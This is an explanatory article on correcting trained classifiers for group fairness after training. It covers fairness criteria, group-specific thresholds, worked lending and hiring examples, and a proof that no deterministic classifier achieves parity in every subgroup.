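# Choosing group fairness criteria after a classifier is trained: what the impossibility results show

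## What does it mean to correct a trained classifier for group fairness?

Banks, employers, courts and colleges use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release before trial or a meeting with an adviser. Sometimes the decisions turn out very differently for men and women, or for people of different races. An organisation in that position can build a new model, or it can keep the model and change the decisions it draws from it. Keeping the model and changing the decisions is post-hoc correction; most technical papers call it post-processing. The fairness at issue is group fairness, which compares statistics between sets of people, such as the share of women and the share of men who get a loan. (Individual fairness, a separate idea, asks that similar people receive similar decisions.)

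### Scores, thresholds and classifiers

A classifier is a rule that gives each person a yes or no decision, possibly by lottery. Usually, a model first uses what the organisation knows about a person, the features $x$, to produce a score, which is the estimated probability that the person's outcome is positive (for a loan, that they repay it). A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

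The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. A false positive is an accepted applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid. If the two cost the same, the best threshold is 0.5, but if a default costs four times what a good loan earns, it is 0.8.

The best possible score is the Bayes-optimal score,

$$\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x),$$

the true probability of a positive outcome, $Y=1$, given a person's features. It still leaves uncertainty, since of two people with identical features one may repay and the other default. Nobody can look $\eta$ up, and with many features most combinations are too rare in any dataset to estimate directly, so learning algorithms approximate it. Theorists often assume the perfect score anyway. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, do so in order to study the problems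 that remain even then, which more data and better training would not cure.

### Six criteria

A fairness criterion specifies which quantity should be equal across groups. In the formulas below, $A$ is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex whose influence on decisions the organisation wants to control. $\hat Y$ is the decision, where 1 means acceptance, and $R$ is the score. Every equation except the one for calibration must hold for every pair of values $a$ and $b$ of $A$.

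| Criterion | Formula | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$ | An employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 30% of the men. |
| Conditional statistical parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid G_k, A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G_k, A=b)$ for each listed group $G_k$ | Among applicants from any one country, women and men have the same chance of a job, though some countries' applicants do better than others'. |
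| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Women who would repay get loans as often as men who would repay. |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | The same, and women who would default also get loans as often as men who would default. |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, A=b)$ | Women who get loans repay as often as men who get loans. |
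| Calibration | $P(Y=1\mid R=v)=v$ for every score $v$ | Of the applicants who score 0.8, 80% repay. |

A group is any set of people within which, or between which, a criterion compares decisions. Whoever lists the groups for conditional statistical parity decides what it can detect. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions, among whom courts would detain black and white defendants at equal rates. Barocas and colleagues imagine an employer who demands more education than the job needs because one group has less of it. Comparing only applicants with equal education would hide what the employer is doing.

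The choice of groups also connects several rows of the table. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) starts from conditional statistical parity and obtains other criteria by changing the groups. His condition is that the decision and the sensitive attribute have zero covariance within each group. When both are binary, this means that acceptance rates within each group are equal across the two values of the attribute. Putting everybody in a single group gives statistical parity. Using only the group of people whose true outcome is positive gives equal opportunity, and adding a second group of people whose true outcome is negative gives equalized odds.

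Predictive parity and calibration do not fit this scheme, because they condition on the decision or the score and compare outcomes. They are also easy to confuse. The Bayes-optimal score is calibrated within any group that the features can define, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can be calibrated in every group and still fail predictive parity after thresholding, as in the example below. Some of the criteria also conflict when groups have different rates of positive outcomes.

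A criterion becomes a fairness constraint once someone adds the groups it covers and the difference it tolerates. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, write the tolerance as $\alpha$. For statistical parity the constraint is then

$$\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)\right| \le \alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, acceptance rates for men and women may differ by five percentage points. Exact equality is the case $\alpha=0$.

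### Why change the decisions and leave the model alone?

An organisation can also intervene earlier, either before or during training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by reweighting or resampling it. This works with any learning algorithm, but Xian and Zhao note that cleaner data does not in general guarantee a fair model. In-processing builds the fairness constraint into training, so the algorithm can optimise accuracy and fairness together, which can give the best trade-off between them. It requires access to the raw data and the training code, and changing the fairness tolerance usually means training the model again.

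Many organisations have no such access. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the software that colleges buy to predict which students will drop out. The vendor chooses the features, the definition of success and the training objective, and the contract generally bars the college from inspecting or altering the model. The college can see the scores, so one of its few options is to change how it uses them.

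Other organisations own the model but cannot afford to retrain it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes a company that sets its tolerance to match current guidelines for a large language model, but the guidelines become stricter some months after launch. Retraining a model of that size to change one number makes little economic sense. The company can instead recompute a pair of thresholds with a short search over scores it already has.

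*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the method in its present form. In 1971, the psychologist Robert Thorndike had already proposed setting different thresholds for different groups on educational tests. The 2016 paper defined equalized odds and equal opportunity and showed how to derive from any existing score a classifier that satisfies them. Building this classifier requires data on how scores, sensitive attributes and true outcomes are jointly distributed, but applying it requires only a person's score and sensitive attribute, plus a random draw where necessary.

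They also proved that correcting a classifier after training sacrifices little performance if the score is good. Correcting the Bayes-optimal score can give the best classifier among all those that satisfy the criterion. When the score is only close to optimal, the extra loss is at most a fixed multiple of the score's distance from the optimal score.

### A small correction, worked through

In this example, a lender has 200 applicants, 100 in each of two groups, and uses a calibrated score with four possible values. The numbers in brackets are the counts of applicants who would repay.

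| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 (40) | 10 (8) |
| 0.6 | 20 (12) | 20 (12) |
| 0.4 | 20 (8) | 20 (8) |
| 0.2 | 10 (2) | 50 (10) |

Both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same, so it starts with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups. It accepts 70 people from group 1 and 30 from group 2. To equalise the acceptance rates, it then raises the threshold to 0.7 for group 1 and lowers it to 0.3 for group 2, and accepts 50 people from each.

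| | Shared: group 1 | Shared: group 2 | Separate: group 1 | Separate: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Accepted | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted, then default | 18 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 10 | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Share of repayers accepted | 84% | 53% | 65% | 74% |
| Share of defaulters accepted | 47% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| Share of accepted who repay | 74% | 67% | 80% | 56% |

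Equalising the acceptance rates raises total errors from 56 to 64 by changing the decisions for 40 people. In group 1, 20 people with a score of 0.6 lose their loans, and in group 2, 20 people with a score of 0.4 gain loans. Of those who lose loans, 12 would have repaid, compared with 8 of those who gain them. No other way of equalising the acceptance rates from these scores makes fewer errors.

Statistical parity does not constrain the quantities in the lower rows. Before the correction, creditworthy people in group 2 were much less likely to get a loan than creditworthy people in group 1, and afterwards they were more likely to get one. The bottom row illustrates Chouldechova's point. Even under the shared threshold, 74% of accepted applicants repay in group 1 and 67% in group 2, although people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. The rates differ because most of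 the accepted people in group 1 scored 0.8, while most of those in group 2 scored 0.6.

A lender who wanted equal opportunity would need a lottery here. The solution that adds the fewest errors, about 62, keeps the threshold of 0.3 for group 2. In group 1, it accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and gives those who score 0.6 a 47% chance, so that 74% of repayers in each group get loans. The lottery is necessary only because so many people share the same score. With a finely graded score, one threshold per group would be enough.

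Even with a separate threshold for each group, equalized odds usually requires some random decisions. Moving a group's threshold traces a curve of possible pairs of true and false positive rates, and two groups' curves may not meet at a useful point. Randomising between two thresholds reaches points below a group's curve, so the lender can reduce accuracy for the group with the more accurate score until its rates match a pair achievable for the other group.

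### What happens on real data

Hardt and colleagues ran the same comparison on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. They measured profit as a share of the maximum, which the lender earns by choosing each group's threshold for profit alone. The lender earned 99.3% of that maximum with one shared threshold, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under statistical parity. These figures depend on the assumed cost of a default, but they show that the choice of criterion can affect a lender's profit much more than the decision to correct at all.

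In theory, correcting a classifier after training can lose accuracy that constrained training would have kept. Woodworth and colleagues (2017) constructed such cases, in which the training method could not represent the Bayes-optimal score. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods in thousands of model evaluations on tabular data (rows and columns, like a lender's records). Correcting the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they were able to run.

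A correction is not always an improvement. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold-setting tool in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where acceptance rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but worsened it in 3 of 4 cases where they differed by less than five. Each of the five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data the model had not trained on, so small samples and overfitting seem to explain much of the problem.

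McConvey and colleagues tried six correction methods on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, using a research model under the restrictions a vendor would impose. The corrections moved errors from some groups to others without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the code measured disadvantage by group size.

### What to fix, and when

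The lender in the example chose the groups (1 and 2), the criterion (equal acceptance rates) and the tolerance (no gap). The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 are specific to these choices. If the lender had accepted a gap of 20 percentage points, it could have left group 1's threshold unchanged and lowered only group 2's, making 60 errors instead of 64. To get parity between men and women within each group, it would have needed data on sex and a new calculation.

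An organisation can settle each of the groups, the criterion and the tolerance before training the model, after training but before computing the correction, or after seeing results. Constrained training generally needs all three at the start. A post-hoc correction needs them only when someone computes it. Alabdulmohsin means this later deadline when he writes that the groups must be fixed, since no useful classifier treats a sensitive attribute evenly inside every possible group. A separate claim is that organisations often cannot fix any of the three before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be used for, whom it will affect or what the law will require. They can train a model without this knowledge and correct it once they know the constraints.

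Choosing a criterion after seeing the results is different again. A lender that has seen the table of outcomes above can claim that its criterion was equal acceptance rates all along and omit the row showing that 80% of one group's borrowers repay, compared with 56% of the other's.

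## Can one classifier be fair to every possible group?

Theorem 2 of Alabdulmohsin's 2020 paper shows that no single correction can make a classifier fair within every possible group. The theorem covers any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others without randomizing, and any sensitive attribute about which the features carry some information. For each such classifier, the population can be divided into two groups so that, within at least one of them, acceptance rates differ across values of the sensitive attribute. The theorem also gives a minimum size for this difference. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which groups matter, and existing decisions may still be unfair within a group that a court or campaigner names years later.

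### An employer who hires women and men at the same rate

If 500 women and 500 men apply for jobs and the employer hires 100 of each, statistical parity holds exactly. The same applicants can also be divided into two different groups, with the 100 women who got jobs and the 400 men who did not in one, and everyone else in the other.

| | Women | Men | Hiring rate, women | Hiring rate, men | Covariance |
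|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Hired women and rejected men | 100 | 400 | 100% | 0% | +0.16 |
| Rejected women and hired men | 400 | 100 | 0% | 100% | −0.16 |

The last column measures how far each group is from parity. It gives the covariance between being a woman and getting a job:

$$C = P(\text{woman and hired}) - P(\text{woman})\,P(\text{hired}).$$

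Among the hired women and rejected men, one person in five is a woman, and only the women were hired, so $C = 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

The covariance between gender and hiring is zero exactly when women and men get jobs at equal rates. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) note in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* that this holds because both variables are binary, so the method cannot handle an attribute with three or more values. If $q$ is the share of women in a group, the covariance equals $q(1-q)$ times the gap in hiring rates, so its size never exceeds 0.25. In a group of 99 women and one man, it is only about 0.01 even if all the women get jobs and the man does not.

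### What the theorem states

Write $f(x)$ for the decision about a person with features $x$, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write $\gamma(x) = P(A=1 \mid X=x)$ for the probability that such a person has the sensitive attribute, and $\bar\gamma$ for the average of $\gamma$ over the population. $C_W$ is the covariance between $f$ and $\gamma$ inside a group $W$, and $W^c$ is everyone outside $W$. Then some group $W$ satisfies

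$$P(W)\,|C_W| + P(W^c)\,|C_{W^c}| \;\ge\; \tfrac12\;\mathbb{E}|\gamma-\bar\gamma|\;\min\{\mathbb{E}f,\;1-\mathbb{E}f\}.$$

The left side is the average absolute covariance. Without the absolute values, +0.16 and −0.16 would cancel, as they do in the figures for all applicants.

The factor $\mathbb{E}|\gamma-\bar\gamma|$ measures how much the features reveal about the attribute. If they reveal every applicant's sex, $\gamma$ is 1 for each woman and 0 for each man. With equal numbers of women and men, every $\gamma$ is 0.5 away from the average, so the factor is 0.5, its largest possible value. The factor is smaller for a rare attribute, even if the features reveal it fully. It is about 0.04 if one applicant in fifty has the attribute. Deleting the column for sex does not bring the factor to zero if the remaining features help predict sex. For example, if they sort the applicants into two equal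 halves, one 60% women and the other 40% women, the factor is 0.1.

The factor $\min\{\mathbb{E}f, 1-\mathbb{E}f\}$ is the smaller of the acceptance rate and the rejection rate. An employer who hires one applicant in a thousand treats almost everyone the same way, by rejecting them, so the factor is only 0.001.

In the example, the bound is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. It holds for every way of choosing 200 of these 1,000 people without a lottery, however good the employer's judgement is. The split in the table reaches 0.16.

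In *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) had obtained a non-quantitative version of this result two years before Alabdulmohsin by translating a theorem about privacy. Dwork and Naor had shown that a useful statistical database always allows somebody with the right background knowledge to learn a sensitive fact. In their example, the database gives average heights by nationality, and somebody who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Gross's height. Conditioning on background knowledge is mathematically the same as restricting attention to part of a population, so the background knowledge in the privacy theorem becomes a group in the translation.

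Datta and colleagues describe a group made up of all the men and the women who did not get jobs, so everyone in it who got a job is a man. With the numbers above, this group has 900 members and a covariance of about −0.05. The remaining 100 people are all women, so their covariance is zero, and the average absolute covariance is 0.044. The average for Alabdulmohsin's split is more than three times as large. More importantly, his bound guarantees that the worst split involves a substantial part of the population, so a sceptic can't dismiss the failing group as a handful of unusual people.

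### The proof

Alabdulmohsin puts a person in $W$ if the person is accepted and has above-average $\gamma$, or is rejected and does not. In the example, $W$ consists of the hired women and the rejected men.

Take any number $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. Since $f$ is always 0 or 1, $f-\beta$ is positive for everyone accepted and negative for everyone rejected. The product $(\gamma-\bar\gamma)(f-\beta)$ is therefore never negative inside $W$ and never positive outside it, whatever the value of $\beta$. Also, $f$ is always at least $m=\min\{\beta,1-\beta\}$ away from $\beta$. Inside $W$ this gives

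$$\mathbb{E}_W[(\gamma-\bar\gamma)(f-\beta)] \;\ge\; m\,\mathbb{E}_W|\gamma-\bar\gamma| .$$

The left side equals the covariance plus a product of two averages, $C_W + (\mathbb{E}_W\gamma-\bar\gamma)(\mathbb{E}_W f-\beta)$. Moving that product across, and repeating the argument outside $W$ with the signs reversed, gives two bounds:

$$C_W \;\ge\; m\,\mathbb{E}_W|\gamma-\bar\gamma| - (\mathbb{E}_W\gamma-\bar\gamma)(\mathbb{E}_W f-\beta),$$

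$$C_{W^c} \;\le\; -m\,\mathbb{E}_{W^c}|\gamma-\bar\gamma| - (\mathbb{E}_{W^c}\gamma-\bar\gamma)(\mathbb{E}_{W^c} f-\beta).$$

The products at the end are the cross terms, and they could in principle cancel everything useful. The way out is to choose $\beta$ halfway between the acceptance rates in $W$ and $W^c$. If those rates differ by $d$, then $\mathbb{E}_W f-\beta = d/2$ and $\mathbb{E}_{W^c} f-\beta = -d/2$. Now multiply each bound by the size of its group and subtract the bound for $W^c$ from the bound for $W$. The cross terms combine into

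$$-\tfrac{d}{2}\left[P(W)(\mathbb{E}_W\gamma-\bar\gamma)+P(W^c)(\mathbb{E}_{W^c}\gamma-\bar\gamma)\right].$$

The bracket is the average of $\gamma-\bar\gamma$ over the whole population, which is zero. What remains is

$$P(W)\,C_W - P(W^c)\,C_{W^c} \;\ge\; m\,\mathbb{E}|\gamma-\bar\gamma| ,$$

and the left side is no larger than the average absolute covariance.

The factor of one half comes from replacing $m$ with a lower bound that does not depend on $W$. The overall acceptance rate is a weighted average of the two groups' acceptance rates, so it is at most their sum, which is $2\beta$. The same argument applies to rejection rates, so $m \ge \tfrac12\min\{\mathbb{E}f,1-\mathbb{E}f\}$.

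In Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's printed version, one cross term has the wrong sign and the other mistakenly subtracts an average from itself. The argument holds with the terms as written above.

In the hiring example both groups have an acceptance rate of 20%, so $d=0$ and $\beta=0.2$. The argument gives 0.1 before the final step and 0.05 after it. The true value is higher mainly because $f$ differs from $\beta$ by 0.8 for the hired women, while the proof uses only 0.2 for them.

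### Constant decisions, uninformative features and lotteries

The bound is zero only if the classifier makes the same decision about everybody or the features carry no information about the attribute (so $\gamma$ is the same for everyone). In both cases the covariance is zero in every group that the features can define, and no other classifier without a lottery achieves this. For example, a lender who accepts all applicants accepts women and men at the same rate in any group. If the features carry no information about an applicant's sex, decisions based on them don't either.

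A lottery that gives every applicant a 20% chance also achieves parity in every group, because everyone has the same chance. If the features reveal sex, any lottery with unequal chances fails. Some woman and some man must have different chances, because if every woman's chance equalled every man's, everyone's would be the same. Those two people form a group without parity.

When the features give only clues about sex, the argument needs two people who differ both in their chance of acceptance, $f$, and in $\gamma$. If they count equally, the covariance between them is $(f_1-f_2)(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)/4$, which is not zero. Such a pair exists unless $f$ or $\gamma$ is constant. To see why, take two people with different values of $\gamma$ and suppose their chances are equal. Any third person differs in $\gamma$ from at least one of them, so a lottery that passes every two-person test must give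 the third person the same chance as well. (With continuous features, small sets of similar people take the place of individuals.)

The minimum in Theorem 2 does not extend to lotteries. If half the applicants have a 20% chance of acceptance and the rest have a 21% chance, the covariance cannot exceed 0.0025 in any group that the features define. For a classifier without a lottery and with the same overall acceptance rate, the theorem would give a minimum of about 0.05. A lottery can therefore come arbitrarily close to parity in every such group, but only by ignoring nearly everything the employer knows about the applicants. Even then, after the draw, the women who won and the men who lost form a group in which all the women were accepted and all the men were rejected.

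### From groups to criteria

Equal opportunity is statistical parity among people whose true outcome is positive, so Theorem 2 also applies to it when those people are treated as the whole population. Suppose 80 women and 80 men would repay a loan, and the lender accepts 60 of each. Equal opportunity holds among the 160, but in the group of the 60 accepted women and the 20 rejected men, every woman gets a loan and no man does.

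A classifier that accepts everyone who would repay satisfies equal opportunity in every group, because it makes the same decision for all of them. This holds even if it also accepts some people who default, though it can still violate statistical parity. A classifier that accepts only some of those who would repay can violate equal opportunity for some group, as long as the features carry some information about the attribute among those who would repay. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, observe that critics could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it misclassified, if the critics may define that group afterwards. The paper calls this "overfitting" a fairness constraint, by analogy with a model that fits the accidents of its training data.

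Changing the groups can turn one criterion into another, so switching later from statistical parity to equal opportunity also amounts to naming a new group. The theorem shows only that fairness fails for some group, which may not be the one this switch names.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) keeps two groups fixed and varies the criteria. It defines a criterion as a function of the features whose average should be equal in both groups. For statistical parity, that function is the classifier's decision. The paper represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector $\delta$ and each criterion as a direction, and a criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to $\delta$. Even when every criterion on a finite checklist holds, $\delta$ is not zero if the groups' data differ at all. The direction of $\delta$ is then another criterion, and it fails because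 a nonzero vector is not at right angles to itself.

Under a further assumption about the data, a longer, well-chosen checklist reduces the largest difference that can remain, though never to zero. The theorem is very general, which also makes it easier to discount. In its basic form it does not involve the classifier, so even a lender who accepts everybody would fail some criterion that detects a difference in the applicants' features.

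Some requirements can hold in every subgroup because they do not demand equal rates. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) require that people with identical records receive identical predictions and that each subgroup's predictions be statistically consistent with its observed outcomes. Their classifier meets both requirements in every subgroup defined by a combination of recorded feature values, because it may decline to predict. If 50 of 100 people with identical records have a positive outcome, accepting or rejecting all 100 would not fit the evidence, so the classifier abstains. On three standard datasets, it was more accurate than the comparison models on the subgroups where it made predictions.

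This does not contradict Theorem 2. The classifier may accept women and men at very different rates where their outcomes differ. Also, the group made up of hired women and rejected men does not generally correspond to one combination of feature values.

### Does it follow that the groups must come first?

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic restate the theorem and draw the corollary that the groups "have to be known in advance". To get there from the theorem takes an argument with more premises than the mathematics alone supplies:

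1. After the correction, anyone may name any group.
2. The corrected classifier must already satisfy the fairness constraint in that group, without a new correction.
3. No useful classifier satisfies the constraint in every group.
4. So somebody must limit the groups before computing the correction.

The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than the published wording. The premises rule out an unlimited choice of groups, but they do not show that the groups must be written out in a short list. Kearns and colleagues work with very large collections of groups defined by a rule. The argument also does not establish whether the groups must be known before training, because $f$ in the theorem is the final decision rule, after any correction.

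**No useful classifier can satisfy every group.** The theorem proves this premise for classifiers without lotteries, and the two-person argument extends it to lotteries if "satisfy" means exact parity. Allowing a larger gap between the sexes helps only if the classifier uses a lottery. Without one, when the features reveal sex, some group always has all its members of one sex accepted and all its members of the other rejected, so no tolerance below 100 percentage points is enough. One could still reject the premise by calling a nearly uniform lottery useful, but few lenders or employers would.

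The weak point of the premise that anyone may name any group is that the worst split depends on the classifier's own decisions. It puts hired women with rejected men, and rejected women with hired men, and it is hard to see who would claim membership in such a group. The hired women have nothing to complain about. The rejected men could object that the women in their group did better, but the rejected women could make the opposite complaint about the men in theirs, and men and women are hired at the same rate overall. Datta and colleagues concede that their own group, built in much the same way, is "contrived".

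A court would probably not help. Wachter, in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), found that anti-discrimination law in North America and Europe does not protect groups created by algorithms unless they correspond to an existing protected group, which they rarely do. Without legal reform, such groups are unlikely to become a new protected class. Wachter thinks the law should protect them, partly because people neither choose nor see their membership. That argument is harder to make for the worst split, since the employer never used it to decide anything. However, the complaint within the split would still be about sex, which the law does protect, although the choice of people to compare would be strange.

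The failing group can also be an ordinary one. *Fairness Through Awareness*, an earlier paper on "subset targeting", points out that parity for a set of people does not imply parity for its subsets. Kearns and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, in which a classifier accepts only the black men and the white women. Men and women are accepted at the same rate, and so are black and white people. With sex as the sensitive attribute, Alabdulmohsin's $W$ consists of the accepted men and the rejected women, which here is the black population. The covariance between sex and acceptance has magnitude 0.25, the highest possible, both in $W$ and among white people. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues also report similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

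Banning groups whose definition mentions the decisions would not help either, because the same group can sometimes be defined without them. If an employer hires everyone with at least five years' experience and rejects everyone else, the hired women and rejected men are the women with at least five years' experience and the men with less.

Datta and colleagues note that if no black woman got a job, their own supposedly contrived group of men and unsuccessful women contains all the black applicants, and the employer may be discriminating against black women in particular. They add that the same pattern among applicants from Spain over the age of 40 might be a fluke. They conjecture, but do not prove, that some simple group of this kind always exists if the set of attributes is rich enough.

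Someone has to decide which groups to exclude as contrived and which to keep as serious, and the conclusion is that they should do so before the correction. So the objection to this premise does not really count against choosing the groups in advance. It does mean that Theorem 2 cannot show whether a classifier can be fair to all the groups that are kept, because the group for which fairness fails may be one of the excluded groups.

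**There will be no new correction.** The argument depends mostly on this premise, but the theorem does not support it. The theorem shows that each classifier fails on some split, which varies with the classifier. It does not show that there is one split on which every classifier fails. If somebody names a new group, the organisation may be able to compute a new correction, provided it has kept the necessary scores and other data.

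In the hiring example, suppose somebody names both groups in the table and demands parity in each. The employer can meet the demand by hiring a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men in each group. That means 20 women and 80 men from one group and 80 women and 20 men from the other, which is still 100 women and 100 men overall. Any way of meeting the demand with 200 hires replaces 160 of the people originally chosen. If they have already started work, the employer can hardly take the jobs back, so the theorem's premise holds. If the employer is only about to use the rule for next year's applicants, nothing in the theorem prevents the change. But the new rule will have its own worst split, consisting of the women it accepts and the men it rejects, and somebody could then demand parity there too.

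## Why does a correction need its constraints named first?

Under Theorem 2, an employer can still compute a new correction whenever somebody names a new group, but has to know the group before starting. The calculation itself requires this, because a correction is the solution to an optimisation problem that minimises errors subject to a list of fairness constraints. Each constraint adds a number to the solution, and this number, called a multiplier, raises the threshold for some people and lowers it for others. If the list is empty, the solution is the ordinary threshold with no correction.

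### From a constraint to a threshold

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the classifier accepts a person with features $x$, so $f$ is always 0 or 1 if there is no lottery. Accepting this person is a mistake with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability $\eta(x)$. The error rate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-f)+(1-\eta)f] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\eta]-\mathbb{E}[(2\eta-1)f].$$

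Only the last term depends on $f$, so minimizing errors means maximizing $\mathbb{E}[(2\eta-1)f]$. Accepting somebody with $\eta=0.8$ adds 0.6 to the total, and accepting somebody with $\eta=0.4$ subtracts 0.2. Without constraints, the best rule accepts everyone with $\eta$ above 0.5.

Alabdulmohsin adds constraints of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[w_k(x)\,f(x)\mid x\in X_k]=b_k,$$

with one constraint for each group $X_k$ in a list of groups that do not overlap. The weight $w_k$ depends on the criterion. For parity between women and men inside $X_k$, let $q_k$ be the share of women in the group. The weight is $1-q_k$ for a woman and $-q_k$ for a man, and $b_k=0$. The left side is then the covariance between being a woman and being accepted.

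The standard way to optimise under a constraint is to subtract a penalty, which is the multiplier $\mu_k$ times the amount by which the rule misses the constraint. Inside group $k$ this gives the Lagrangian

$$\mathbb{E}[(2\eta-1)f\mid X_k]-\mu_k\big(\mathbb{E}[w_k f\mid X_k]-b_k\big)=\mathbb{E}[(2\eta-1-\mu_k w_k)\,f\mid X_k]+\mu_k b_k .$$

Once $\mu_k$ has a value, each person can be considered separately. Accepting a person increases the total if $2\eta-1>\mu_k w_k$ and reduces it if $2\eta-1<\mu_k w_k$. If the two sides are equal, any lottery is as good as any other. The rule is therefore to accept when

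$$\eta(x)>\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mu_k w_k(x).$$

The last step is to find a $\mu_k$, and odds for any lottery, that make the rule satisfy the constraint. The rule's penalty is then zero, as it is for every other rule that satisfies the constraint. None of those rules has a larger total, so none makes fewer errors.

For parity between women and men, the threshold is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mu_k(1-q_k)$ for women in group $k$ and $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mu_k q_k$ for men. The group's single multiplier $\mu_k$ moves the two thresholds in opposite directions from $\tfrac12$, and the threshold for the less common sex moves further. If women are a tenth of the group, their threshold moves nine times as far as the men's, because accepting one more woman changes the women's acceptance rate nine times as much as accepting one more man changes the men's.

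The lender from the first section had two groups of equal size, so treating membership of group 1 as the sensitive attribute gives $q=0.5$. A multiplier of 0.8 then produces the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3. Any multiplier between 0.4 and 1.2 leads to the same decisions, because no applicant has a score between the possible thresholds for their group.

A multiplier is the number of extra errors the lender must accept for each step towards parity. To close the gap by one percentage point, this lender either turns away an applicant from group 1 who scores 0.6 or accepts one from group 2 who scores 0.4. Either option adds 0.2 expected errors. Closing the whole gap of 40 points therefore adds 8 errors (from 56 to 64), and closing half of it adds 4.

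### What Theorem 1 adds

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists whenever some uniform lottery, which gives everybody the same chance of acceptance, satisfies all the constraints. Any uniform lottery satisfies parity. A lottery that satisfies the constraints shows that they are compatible, and the multipliers then exist by a standard result in convex optimisation (strong duality under Slater's condition).

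Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived separate thresholds for different groups in 2017, but they assumed that the true probabilities were spread smoothly between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 drops this assumption and allows a lottery among people exactly at the threshold. The proof first adds a small term that discourages extreme values of $f$, so that the chance of acceptance rises gradually from 0 to 1 along a ramp. It then shrinks the width of the ramp to zero.

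The theorem's wording is slightly misleading because it gives each group $X_k$ a single threshold, which is correct only if the weight is the same for everybody in the group. With parity between women and men inside a group, the weight differs by sex, so Proposition 2 of the same paper shifts the threshold by an amount that depends on both the group and the sensitive attribute. If sex can only be estimated from the features, the weight uses the probability that a person is a woman instead of their recorded sex, and the threshold varies from person to person.

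The derivation shows that an organisation must specify the groups, the criterion and the tolerance before it can compute a correction. The groups determine how many multipliers there are and whose decisions to average, and the criterion determines the weights. The tolerance determines how large the multipliers must be, and a constraint that the original classifier already satisfies gets a multiplier of zero. The organisation can make these choices after the model is trained, since the calculation starts from a finished score.

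### When a lottery is necessary

Alabdulmohsin illustrates the need for lotteries with a population of three types, described by a single feature that equals −1, 0 or 1. The table shows 120 such people, and the sensitive attribute is whether a person is a woman.

| Feature | People | Women | Men | True probability $\eta$ | Best chance of acceptance under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
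| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes of types −1 and 1 are certain, so an accurate classifier rejects all of type −1 and accepts all of type 1. It therefore accepts 20 of the 50 men, or 40%. Parity requires the same rate for the 70 women, or 28 acceptances. These must all come from the 40 women of type 0, so each of those women has a 70% chance of acceptance.

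A rule without a lottery has to treat all 40 women of type 0 alike. If it accepts them, the acceptance rate is 57% for women and 40% for men. If it rejects them, it accepts no women. The only rules without a lottery that achieve parity accept everybody or nobody. Rejecting everybody leads to 40 expected errors, twice as many as with the lottery.

In this population, the expected number of errors is 20 with or without the parity constraint, because people of type 0 are equally likely to have either outcome and any decision about them is wrong half the time. The multiplier is zero, the threshold stays at 0.5, and the constraint affects only the odds of the lottery.

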